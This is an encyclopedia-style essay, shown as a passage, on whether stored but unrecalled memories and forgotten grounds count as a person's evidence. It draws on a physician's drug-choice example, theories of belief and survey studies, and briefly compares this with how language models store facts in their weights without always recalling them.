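# Stored but unretrieved information as evidence: dispositional belief, forgotten evidence and network weights

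## What it means for stored information to count as evidence

A central idea in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is that what people should believe depends on their evidence. But people hold far more information in memory than they have in mind at any moment, and they often keep a belief long after forgetting how they formed it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this stored or partly forgotten information counts as a person's evidence. Psychologists have studied what people store in memory and what they can retrieve. Language model researchers have met a related puzzle, since a model can store a fact but fail to produce it when asked.

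The disagreement can affect practical decisions, such as a physician's choice between two drugs for a patient who already takes another medicine. Drug A is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it interacts with that medicine. Drug B is worth 6 for certain. Given everything the physician has in mind, including how reliable she thinks her memory is, the chance of an interaction is 2%. Years ago she learned a fact that would raise the chance to 30%, but she does not now recall it.

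To find the expected value of a drug, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results.

| | Without the stored fact (2%) | With the stored fact (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 | 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 100 = −23 |
| Drug B | 6 | 6 |
| Better choice | A | B |

If *p* is the chance of an interaction, drug A is worth 10 − 110*p*, which equals drug B's value of 6 when *p* is about 3.6%. If a forgotten fact raised the chance only to 3%, A would still be better, at 6.7, and nobody would need to decide whether the fact counted as evidence. The fact in the example raises the chance well above 3.6%, so the better choice on her evidence is A if that evidence excludes the fact and B if it includes it. More arithmetic can't settle which drug to choose, because the probability in an expected-value calculation always depends on some body of information,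 and someone has to decide what that body includes before the calculation can start.

Cases of this kind are familiar in ethics, where Donald Regan introduced them in 1980 and Frank Jackson later reworked them. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, describes a version by Michael Zimmerman in which a physician can treat a skin complaint with one of three drugs. Two of the drugs each have an even chance of curing the complaint completely (worth 50) or killing the patient (worth −100), for an expected value of −25. The third is certain to bring a partial cure worth 40. One of the risky drugs would in fact cure the patient, but the physician never learned which. Zimmerman holds that she ought to give the safe drug anyway, because it has the greatest expectable value for her, and he defines the probabilities as the degrees of belief that the evidence available to her warrants.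 Smith rejects his argument for this view of obligation, but his definition raises the question of whether evidence would count as "available" if the physician had learned which drug kills and could not recall it. According to Smith, Zimmerman wants the calculation to use information immediately available to the agent. That seems to exclude a fact she cannot bring to mind, but it is less clear whether it excludes one she would recall after ten seconds' thought.

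Other ways of stating the agent's position leave the same question open. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes the beliefs an agent actually has from those it would be rational to have in her position, and does the same for probabilities and values. Jackson works with actual beliefs, and he also requires that a guide to action "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". The physician may still believe the fact she is not recalling, in which case it meets the first requirement but perhaps not the second. Mason prefers to ask what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances, and the answer depends on whether a reasonable agent would have remembered the fact. Whiting and Way list several things that could make up an agent's perspective: the evidence she has, her justified beliefs, what she knows, or what she is in a position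 to know. A fact that she once learned and cannot now retrieve could easily fall under some of these and not others.

### Evidence and support

Evidence, in the sense that matters here, is the kind of thing that can make a difference to what it is reasonable for someone to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) contrasts this with the everyday sense, in which evidence is often a physical object, such as a bloodied knife. A knife in a locked drawer makes no difference to what it is reasonable for a detective to believe if the detective has never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* starts from a broad notion of evidence as any information relevant to whether a proposition is true, then restricts it to information that the person in some sense mentally possesses. Having evidence, or evidence possession, is the relation a person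 must bear to information for it to count toward what that person should believe.

Evidentialism, whose main defenders are Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, is the thesis that a person is justified in believing something at a given time if and only if the evidence the person has at that time supports it. The thesis leaves open what it is to have evidence, and proposed answers range from counting only what the person has in mind at that moment to counting everything the person has stored. Reliabilists face the same question, because although they tie a belief's justification to the reliability of the process that produced it, they usually allow that contrary evidence can undo that justification. They therefore need to know which contrary evidence a person has.

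What a person has reason to believe depends on their total evidence. If a man tells you that his name is Fritz, you have reason to believe him. If you then learn that he is a pathological liar, his statement no longer supports the belief, and if a credible witness tells you that his name is Leopold, you have direct evidence against it. Philosophers call both kinds of information defeaters. The report that he is a liar is an undercutting defeater, and the witness's testimony is a rebutting one. The physician's stored fact is a rebutting defeater for the belief that drug A is safe. If she had instead learned that the trial behind the 2% figure was badly run, that would have been an undercutting defeater. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If she had also read, but failed to recall, a retraction of the report about the interaction, her total stored information would favour drug A again. A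 rule that counts all stored information as evidence must include reassuring items as well as alarming ones, so one cannot predict whether it will strengthen or weaken the case for a belief without knowing what else is stored.

A body of evidence supports a proposition when it makes the proposition reasonable to believe. On one standard account, it does this when it makes the proposition more likely true than false. In the physician's case, the chance that the drugs will *not* interact is 98% without the stored fact and 70% with it. Both are over one half, so, oddly, this account justifies her in believing that there will be no interaction either way, even though the stored fact changes which drug is better. Whether a stored fact counts as evidence can therefore affect a decision even when it doesn't change which yes-or-no beliefs are justified.

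Support may require more than probability. Feldman describes a beginning logic student who looks at an argument and believes it is valid. The rules she has learned entail that it is valid, but she cannot yet see how, and she does not seem justified in her belief. Similarly, a physician could recall that the patient's medicine slows a certain liver enzyme but fail to see that this bears on drug A. Failing to connect two pieces of information is easy to confuse with failing to retrieve one of them, but the two failures need separate treatment.

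What a person's evidence supports can also differ from what the person believes on the basis of that evidence. Someone may have excellent reasons for a belief but hold it out of wishful thinking. Philosophers then say that the person has propositional justification, because she has the reasons, but lacks doxastic justification, because her belief is not based on them. (The usual view is that a belief is based on a piece of evidence when the evidence causes it in the right way.) Suppose the physician picks drug B because she likes the packaging. If the stored fact is part of her evidence, then her evidence favours B, but her choice is not based on it. The dispute over stored information is primarily about propositional justification, that is, about what the person's evidence supports. Blame is a separate question, since one can hold that her evidence favoured B and also that nobody could fault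 her for choosing A.

### Four conditions of a stored fact

"She does not now recall it" is vague, and the fact could be in any of four conditions.

A physician may believe that a drug has a certain interaction without thinking about it at the moment. She is busy with the dose, but if a nurse asked her about interactions, she would answer at once. Nearly all beliefs are normally in this state, since only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the fore of the mind at one time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on belief. A belief that a person is now considering is an occurrent belief. One that she has but is not considering is a dispositional belief, also called a standing or stored belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* compares the two to a song on a computer, which can be stored without playing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive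 Science describes the view that beliefs are mental representations. On that view, a standing belief becomes occurrent when its content becomes active, for example by entering working memory, the small part of memory that holds what a person is currently using. Some philosophers doubt that a person strictly believes a fact she is not considering.

Or she may ask herself the question directly and fail to recall the fact, though it is still in memory and the right cue, perhaps the name of the colleague who warned her, would bring it back. The Internet Encyclopedia's article on evidentialism gives a similar example. Fifteen years ago, a man heard from a reliable source that a particular newscaster nearly always gets the news wrong. The testimony is still in his long-term memory, but he cannot recall it. When someone asks about this newscaster, he reasons that most newscasters are reliable and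 that this one probably is too.

A person may also have stored a fact that ordinary prompting would not bring to mind. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, discusses a case from the philosopher Kevin McCain. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and psychological therapy, and she has had none.

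Finally, the fact may no longer be stored anywhere in the physician's memory. No cue or therapy could then restore it, although she could learn it again. Feldman's term "total possible evidence" covers all the information stored in a person's mind, so it includes Sara's memory of the rain but not a lost fact.

In ordinary talk, "forgetting" covers several of these cases. Frise (2023), in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, notes that some forgetting consists in trying and failing to reach information that memory still holds, and that on some views a person in that state still knows what she has forgotten. It is much harder to maintain that she knows information she has lost. Psychologists make the same distinction by calling an item available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under given conditions. When someone fails to recall an item, neither she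 nor an observer can tell from that failure whether the item is still in memory. Only a later success, with a better cue, shows that it was there, and repeated failures never quite show that it was not. Accessibility also comes in degrees and varies with the prompt, so there is no sharp distinction between the case of the newscaster and that of Sara's rainy day.

On the prevailing view in psychology, memory stores information, but remembering partly reconstructs its content by combining what memory kept with background knowledge and cues from the moment of recall. What a person remembers may therefore differ from what they first took in, and it can be hard to say exactly which fact was stored. Psychologists gave up an older picture during the twentieth century, in which recall simply retrieves what perception put in. Plato likened memory to a wax tablet that keeps impressions, and many philosophers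 since have written as if this older picture were correct.

### Forgetting a fact and forgetting its grounds

A person can also remember a fact but forget their reasons for believing it. Suppose the physician clearly remembers that these two medicines interact, but not whether she learned this from a large trial or from a rival company's salesman. Most people have many beliefs like this. For example, they know a friend's name but can't remember who told them. When someone still holds a belief but has forgotten their original grounds for it, philosophers call those grounds "forgotten evidence".

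A person can lose the evidence for a belief very quickly. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia's article on memory, a tired guest at a noisy party hears that someone is from Santa Fe, forms the belief, and immediately forgets having been told. The belief is still before the guest's mind, but its grounds are gone. It is just as common for a belief to sit unconsidered in memory with its original evidence stored beside it. The problem of stored beliefs, or what justifies beliefs that are not before the mind, is therefore separate from the problem of forgotten evidence, and solving one may not help solve the other. The grounds of a belief can themselves be in any of the four conditions. Someone who says "I can't remember how I know that" may have evidence that a cue would bring back, or the evidence may no longer exist.

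Forgetting can also remove a reason for doubt. If the physician once believed that drug A was safe, then heard of the interaction, and later forgot that warning but still believed the drug was safe, philosophers would call it forgotten defeat. The opening example is similar, except that the warning may still be in her memory.

### How a language model holds facts

A language model is a program that continues text using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, often many billions of them, are set during training. The program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. When someone types a question, the program turns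 each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights. The temporary values this produces are the activations. The program uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A fact from the training text is stored in the weights as a tendency, not as a separate entry that one could look up, and it affects the answer only if the input leads to activations that make the right words probable.

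A fact can also reach the model through the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final may have absorbed this outdated fact, and a user can supply the newer result in the question. The model's weights then favour one answer while the prompt contains another, and which one the model gives varies with the model and even with the wording of the question.

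A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding from recall. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and recalls the fact if it can give it when asked in other ways. In their example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band first played there. They test for encoding by giving the model the original passage up to the answer and checking whether it completes the sentence. They also test models with and without thinking, which is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. That text becomes part of the input for every later step, so a name the model writes down can serve as a cue for the fact it failed to give at first.

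## Arguments and surveys on whether an unconsidered fact is still believed

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. If both claims are right, the physician's stored fact about the drug interaction is part of her evidence only if she still believes it while thinking about something else. Some other accounts of evidence require belief but not knowledge. It therefore makes sense to ask whether people believe facts they are not considering before asking whether those facts are evidence.

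### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Much of this debate relies on a distinction that the philosopher Robert Audi drew in 1994 between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in a review of Audi's collected papers, illustrates a dispositional belief with a person typing an email, who believes that her computer has a qwerty keyboard although she isn't thinking about it. The same person would agree at once that 4,817 is greater than 362, but she has almost certainly never considered that pair of numbers, and it would be odd to credit her with a separate belief about every pair. Until someone asks, she has only a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief she does not yet have.

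Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe by how the person arrives at the proposition. Someone who retrieves it from memory already believed it, while someone who can reach it only by forming a belief, for instance through a quick inference, merely had a disposition to believe it. A physician who answers a nurse's question by recalling that two drugs interact therefore already believed that they do. If she instead recalls only that one drug slows a liver enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down the other drug, and then works out that the two must interact, she previously had only a disposition to believe it.

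On Audi's account, a person has a disposition to believe a proposition when the causes of the belief are already in place, so that she need only think of the proposition to believe it. This is more than the ability to acquire the belief. Someone who has never looked at a map of Finland could acquire the belief that Tampere is north of Helsinki, but merely thinking of the proposition wouldn't convince her.

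The test is harder to apply when memory holds something other than a ready-made proposition. Audi imagines someone so absorbed in a conversation that she sees a bird fly past without forming any belief about it. If a friend later asks whether she saw a blue bird, she may recall the sight and say yes, and Audi suggests that she may form the belief only then. If so, she had stored the information but believed nothing about the bird's colour until she recalled the image. In another of his examples, a man looking at a field is justified in believing that it has more than 289 blades of grass well before this proposition occurs to him. Both cases suggest that information can support a belief before the person has any belief with that content, so anyone who limits evidence to beliefs has to explain where the support comes from.

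### Two theories of belief

Audi's test presupposes that memory can contain a belief, and philosophers disagree about what that means. According to representationalism, the more popular theory, a person believes something when her mind contains a representation with that content and uses it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about it for several days. Kai remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, and tells her. Representationalists say that Kai's memory had kept a representation of the fact, which the video led Kai to retrieve.

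Representationalists require that a person not only store a representation but also be able to use it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. This condition is easy to apply to Kai but much less clear for Sara, who could recall a rainy day from her early childhood only after years of therapy. Her memory contains a representation, but she is hardly ready to use it. To say whether Sara believes that it rained, a representationalist has to decide how hard a representation can be to retrieve and still count as a belief.

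Dispositionalists instead identify a belief with a pattern in what a person is inclined to do, feel and think. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes the pattern for someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. She is inclined to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to be surprised if she finds none, and to draw conclusions such as that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, but the more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it. Whether she has the belief doesn't depend on what happens inside her head to produce the pattern.

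People often fail to act on a belief that they plainly have. A man who is stingy with his beer, for example, may deny having any. Schwitzgebel excuses such failures when the person would fit the pattern again once circumstances changed, but he does not think that any explicit rule could separate the excused failures from the rest. This makes memory lapses hard to classify. If the physician's mind goes blank for ten seconds because a pager went off, the lapse looks excusable. But a dispositionalist has little reason to say that she believes the interaction exists if she would fail to recall it on most days, in most clinics and with most patients, because she then mostly lacks the pattern.

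### A name that slowly fades

Schwitzgebel has used gradual forgetting to argue against representationalism. At college he could easily recall the surname of his roommate's best friend. Years later he could no longer reliably produce it but would have picked it out from a few similar names. Later still he would have recognised it only some of the time, and in the end not at all. He sees no moment at which he stopped believing that this was the man's name. In the middle years he was in an in-between state, in which it is not quite right to say either that he believed it or that he didn't. He argues that representations are a poor model for a belief that fades, because a representation is either present or absent.

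Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism, reply that the story leaves out the facts needed to decide the case. The name may be gone from memory or merely inaccessible. Even if storage is all or nothing, a person may be able to reach a stored representation quickly or slowly, under many conditions or only a few, and for some purposes but not others. For example, a person with partial access may recognise a name but be unable to recall it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose testing the person under different conditions to find out which kind of failure has occurred.

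On a dispositional theory, belief in a half-forgotten fact weakens as recall gets worse. If evidence had to be believed, some facts would be in-between cases of evidence as well, and there might be no definite answer about which drug the physician should choose. On a representational theory, she may fully believe the fact until its representation disappears, even as her access to it gets steadily worse. That leaves open whether evidence requires access as well as belief.

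In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who has received an email saying that a bridge on his route is closed. Ben drives towards it anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. The next day he does it again, and he also forgets to leave extra time for the trip. Schwitzgebel regards this as another in-between case, because Ben would say the bridge was closed if asked but keeps acting as if it were open. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Ben believes the bridge is closed but fails to access the belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, likewise argue that representationalists can explain such cases, so the cases don't give Schwitzgebel's theory the advantage he claims for it.

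### Objections to the dispositional theory

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main complaint is that dispositionalists describe what believers do without explaining it. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. In the same way, they argue, a disposition to look in the fridge can't produce a trip to the kitchen unless some mental event triggers it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that beliefs don't cause anything, but this is hard to accept, because people draw conclusions from their beliefs and drawing a conclusion is a causal process.

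They also point to an old experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Some participants had to make a pile of spades and clubs, and others a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the people given the negative instruction were slower and made more mistakes. A representationalist can say that they were using a more complicated representation, with two negations. A dispositionalist can add "sorts slowly" to the list of dispositions that go with the negative instruction, but that only restates the result.

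Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use the example of the sleeper effect, in which someone dismisses a claim because she read it in a newspaper she distrusts, but finds it more convincing over time as she stops associating it with the newspaper. They ask why a disposition should get stronger when she never exercises it. Whatever the answer, the effect is hard to describe without mentioning something that persists in memory and changes there.

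Representationalists can also explain how people keep inconsistent beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton and a nearby railway line were parallel, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suppose memory keeps beliefs in separate fragments and people rarely consult two fragments at once. If they are right, a person can have a belief in one fragment and a defeater for it in another. For example, the physician may draw on her belief that drug A is safe when she thinks about dosing, and on her belief that it interacts with other medicines when she thinks about the colleague who warned her.

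Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. One problem he raises is that there are far too many candidates for storage. A person who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, and it is unclear which of these beliefs she has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that measuring response times could settle this, because inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. On their view, she should agree that there are eight planets sooner than she agrees that there are fewer than 127. This is a laboratory version of Audi's test, although Audi thinks that a person can act on a disposition to believe as promptly as on a dispositional belief. A small difference in speed could also have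 other explanations, such as the greater familiarity of the sentence about eight planets.

The experiments give good reason to think that people store representations that affect behaviour, but less reason to think that a belief is a representation. A dispositionalist can accept that some stored item causes the trip to the fridge, much as a psychologist can accept that something in the brain causes a person to be outgoing without defining "outgoing" as having that thing in the brain. For questions about evidence, the representational theory has a practical advantage because it separates what is in memory from what a person can retrieve. A dispositionalist can draw the same distinction, but has to describe it in terms of information rather than belief.

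### Palermos's case against dispositional beliefs

Both theories allow that people believe many things they aren't considering. Palermos (2018), in *Epistemic presentism*, argues instead that people believe only what they are currently considering, and that everything else in memory is a disposition to believe. His argument starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he needs to remember.

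Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Otto's notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in hers. It is reliably available, he uses it routinely and easily, and he trusts what he finds in it more or less automatically. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They rely on common-sense functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the role that our everyday understanding of the mind gives it. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether information that plays the role of a belief is inside the skull.

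But many other things also meet these conditions. A woman who can call a directory service from her phone has quick, reliable access to thousands of numbers, but it seems absurd to say that she already believes what each one is. Katalin Farkas describes Lotte, who has downloaded 37 searchable volumes of European history from a source she trusts completely. By the same reasoning, Lotte already believes everything in them. Palermos calls this result "knowledge bloat" and sees three ways to respond: accept it, give up common-sense functionalism, or deny that Inga had the belief before she recalled it.

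Robert Rupert would give up common-sense functionalism. He points out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people remember material better when they make the connections within it themselves, and old learning can interfere with new learning. If having such quirks is part of what makes something a memory, Otto's notebook isn't one. Clark objects that an alien whose memory lacked these quirks would still remember things. Palermos agrees with Clark but also finds knowledge bloat unacceptable, so he concludes that neither Inga nor Otto believed anything about the museum until they retrieved the address.

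Palermos admits that his three options are not strictly the only ones. Clark and Chalmers considered a further condition, that the person must have consciously accepted the information at some point. That would exclude the telephone directory and whatever Lotte hasn't read. They dropped it because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. These cases are unusual, though, and someone could well prefer to exclude them rather than accept that people believe what is in the telephone directory. The argument therefore shows that attributing the belief to Inga has unwelcome consequences, but not that denying it is the least objectionable way to avoid them.

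Denying that people still believe facts they aren't considering also has consequences that are hard to accept. If someone asks when a reading group meets, a natural answer is, "I don't know, but Helen does", although Helen is probably thinking about something else. On Palermos's view that answer is false. A surgeon in dreamless sleep would know no surgery, and nobody would know what they had for breakfast until the question came up. Palermos explains the ordinary way of talking as a harmless illusion, like one that occurs in vision. People seem to see the whole scene in sharp colour, although the eye picks up detail and colour well only near the centre of gaze. They find detail wherever they look, so it seems to have been there all along. Similarly, he suggests, Helen could answer so quickly that people credit her with having known already. This may explain why we talk as we do, but it doesn't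 show that we are wrong, because many philosophers mean this same quick access when they say that Helen knows.

Palermos allows for beliefs that aren't conscious. A driver lost in a daydream who stops at a red light believes that the light is red, because that belief is guiding what he does at that moment. Frise notes in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (2018) that some philosophers use "occurrent" to mean "conscious" and others use it to mean "active". He also draws on memory research to question whether memory stores beliefs at all. The physician's unrecalled fact is neither conscious nor active, so Palermos would say that she doesn't believe it.

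A philosopher could accept everything Palermos says about belief and still include the physician's stored fact in her evidence. One of his own arguments, about people who have propositional but not doxastic justification, supports this. He finds it hard to see how someone could believe both a conclusion and good reasons for it without holding the conclusion at least partly for those reasons. He explains such cases by saying that the person doesn't really believe the reasons and is only disposed to believe them, but he still counts her as having the justification. So on his account, information that a person does not currently believe can support what she believes.

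### Storing information without believing it

An older example also separates storing information from believing it. In 1966, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher described a painter who paints a detailed farmyard and is convinced that he made it up. In fact he saw this farmyard as a child, and the painting matches it because of what he saw. Martin and Deutscher concluded that he remembers the scene without believing that it ever existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he may remember the scene, or what it looked like, without remembering *that* there was such a farm. If so, he is not a counterexample to the claim that remembering a fact requires believing it.

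That reply defends a theory about remembering facts, but the painter still has accurate information about a real place. If someone convinced him that the farm was real, he could use that information to say where the barn stood in relation to the pond. He lacks any sign that the image comes from the past. The physician could be in a similar position if "drug A" and "bleeding" came to mind together and she attributed the association to her own anxiety. She would have retrieved the content without recognising that she had learned it, and it is unclear whether she should give it any weight.

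Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) deals with information that its owner can't use in this way at all. Subdoxastic states are psychological states that help produce a person's beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. The rules of grammar are a standard example. A fluent speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ill-formed, and many linguists explain this by supposing that her mind contains a large set of grammatical rules. She can't state most of them, and might not recognise them in a textbook.

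Stich's more important point is that such states are cut off from general reasoning. Suppose a speaker's mind uses a certain rule to process sentences, and she believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken about language. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though she could do so at once if she *believed* that the rule was correct. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one, whereas the stored rule contributes only to judgments about sentences.

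This gives a better reason for denying belief than difficulty of recall does. Once a cue brings the drug interaction to mind, the physician can use it to choose a treatment, warn a colleague or doubt a textbook. No ordinary cue would let the speaker use the grammatical rule in that way. If she reads about the rule in a linguistics book and accepts it, she acquires a new belief rather than retrieving an old one. Her evidence that a sentence is ill-formed is more plausibly the fact that it strikes her as wrong than the rule that makes it do so. But the isolation may be a matter of degree, and someone who can use a stored item for only a few tasks falls between the physician and the speaker.

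### Radford's examinee and the surveys

Colin Radford argued in 1966 that people can know something without believing it. In his example, a man answers questions about English history. He is sure he doesn't know the answers and thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right because he once learned them. Radford thought the man knew these dates, since he had learned them and could still produce them, but didn't believe his answers, since he had no confidence in them.

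Philosophers who think that knowledge requires belief have two obvious replies. They can say that the man doesn't know the dates, because he has too little reason to trust his answers to be justified in them. Or they can say that he does believe the dates but mistakenly thinks he doesn't. For decades philosophers relied on their own intuitions about the case, but in the 2010s several began surveying other people.

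Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel published a survey in 2013 that included a new version of Radford's example. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and has recently recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend. When she reaches the question about it, the teacher announces that time is nearly up. Kate panics, can't recall the date, and guesses "1603", which is correct. Most participants said Kate knew the date, but far fewer said she believed it. The survey also included Ben and the closed bridge, a teacher whose unconscious prejudice conflicts with her stated views, a man frightened by a film he knows is fiction, and a husband who deceives himself about his wife's affair.

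If more people say that Kate knows the date than say that she believes it, some people must be willing to say that she knows it without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggested that people treat knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Kate can produce the right date, and does, but under pressure she doesn't tend to think and act like someone who is sure of it.

David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in the same year that the word "believe" had misled the participants. Kate feels no conviction and isn't consciously judging that Elizabeth died in 1603, so in one sense she doesn't believe it. But her panic only masks a dispositional belief, much as packing a glass in foam keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile. They argued that she draws on this belief when she makes what looks like a lucky guess. Rose and Schaffer ran new versions of the five studies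 with questions that brought out the dispositional sense of "believe", and removed possible sources of bias, such as the moral wrongdoing in one of the stories. This time people's answers fitted the view that anyone who knows something also believes it.

Rose and Schaffer's result shows that the original gap depends on how people understand the question. It is weaker evidence that people's ordinary concept of belief is the dispositional one, because a question that explains what it is to have a belief one can't access at the moment also suggests to participants that such beliefs exist. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel could accept the new answers and say that Rose and Schaffer had asked whether Kate still had the *information*, which nobody doubted.

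Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood published four further studies in 2013, in which many people again attributed knowledge without belief. Some of their examples had nothing to do with memory or panic. In one, many participants said that God knows things but not that he believes them. They are unlikely to have thought that God has trouble accessing a fact, so masking can't explain every such answer. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood proposed that people often use "believe" to mean something like conviction. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri later distinguished "thin" belief, which is taking something to be true and storing it as information, from "thick" belief, which also involves some commitment or emotional endorsement. They argued that people treat knowledge as requiring only thin belief. This accounts for both sets of results fairly well. Kate thinly believes that Elizabeth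 died in 1603, but respondents may deny that she believes it because they have thick belief in mind.

These surveys are good evidence about how people use the words "know" and "believe". They undermine the claim that knowledge obviously requires belief, at least in the everyday sense of "belief". They can't show whether Kate's mind contains a representation of the date, since the participants knew only what was in the story. They also didn't cover what Kate should have believed. Someone could think that she knew the date but that, given how unsure she felt, it would have been unreasonable for her to bet her savings on it.

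Williamson holds that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. On his account, if the participants are right that Kate knows the date, then the date is part of her evidence. But their choice of words doesn't establish that she knows it, and a philosopher who limits evidence to what a person can bring to mind will reject Williamson's account because of cases like this one.

Kate's case is also a poor guide to the physician's, because Kate's memory works well enough for her to write the right answer, whereas the physician's stored fact has no effect on her choice of drug. Ben is more like the physician, since he has information that would change his route but drives towards the bridge as though he didn't. To learn what people think about evidence in such cases, a survey would have to ask whether it was reasonable for Ben, given everything he had to go on, to expect the bridge to be open.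 Someone could answer no while being unsure whether he believed, at that moment, that it was closed.

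## Test cases on which stored items a person has as evidence

Anyone who accepts that people believe things they aren't considering has to explain what makes those beliefs reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who learned in elementary school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state and has known it ever since. While she is parking her car, nothing in her experience relates to Lincoln, but she still seems justified in believing that he came from Illinois. Most of what anyone knows is likewise unrelated to their experience at any given moment.

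In 1999 Alvin Goldman used this point against internalism, the view that a person's mental life alone determines what she is justified in believing. He argued that at any moment nearly all of a person's beliefs are stored, and that her conscious state almost never includes anything that would justify them. If only conscious states can justify, then almost none of her beliefs are justified, although many of them plainly amount to knowledge. Goldman called this the problem of stored beliefs. Frise (2016) writes in *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs* that George Pappas discovered the problem in 1980 and Thomas Senor directed it at internalism in 1993.

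Goldman asks what supports a stored belief, whereas the physician's case is about using a stored belief as evidence for something else. Answering either question requires a rule about which stored items a person has as evidence.

### The narrow view and sleep

In 1988, Feldman proposed that a person has as evidence only the information stored in her mind that is both available and acceptable. Acceptability excludes items such as beliefs she holds for no good reason, and Feldman says little more about it. He counts an item as available only if she is currently thinking of it. Perrine states the result as the narrow view, on which a person's evidence at a given time consists of the occurrent mental states she has at that time.

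On this rule, the physician's evidence favours drug A as long as she isn't thinking of the interaction, even if she would remember it the moment a nurse asked. That sounds wrong, but a defender of the narrow view can reasonably reply that she had a duty to look for more evidence by stopping to think before prescribing, and that a person can have this duty whatever her present evidence supports.

The reply doesn't help with sleep. Perrine knows that he is a brother and that he is over 18, even in dreamless sleep. Evidentialists usually say that knowledge requires justification, so if they add the narrow view, they have to conclude that a sleeper knows almost nothing. Feldman was inclined to accept a moderate scepticism of this kind. Moon, in *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep*, considers the suggestion that people are speaking loosely when they say that a sleeper knows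 his own name. But people who say that a door sensor knows someone has walked past take it back when asked whether the sensor *really* knows, and they don't take back what they say about the sleeper.

Moon also describes a case in which the person is awake. Connie has many justified beliefs about Max, including that he is a criminal and wants to kill her. She sees him in a shop, thinks "That's Max; I had better get out of here" and slips away, without any of those beliefs becoming conscious. A second woman has the same conscious thoughts and also slips away, but has no such beliefs about Max. Only Connie seems rational, yet on the narrow view the two women have the same evidence, at least if "occurrent" means "conscious".

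Connie's beliefs guide what she does, however, while the physician's stored fact has no influence on her at all. So someone could count active unconscious information as evidence and still exclude the physician's stored fact. Moon himself has come to think that unconscious beliefs do nothing to justify conscious ones, though he expects most evidentialists to find this hard to accept. The short book *About Time (and Place and Memory)* also defends the narrow view, under the name "strong internalism", but concedes that it is much less popular than its internalist rivals.

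### The wide view and Sara's rainy day

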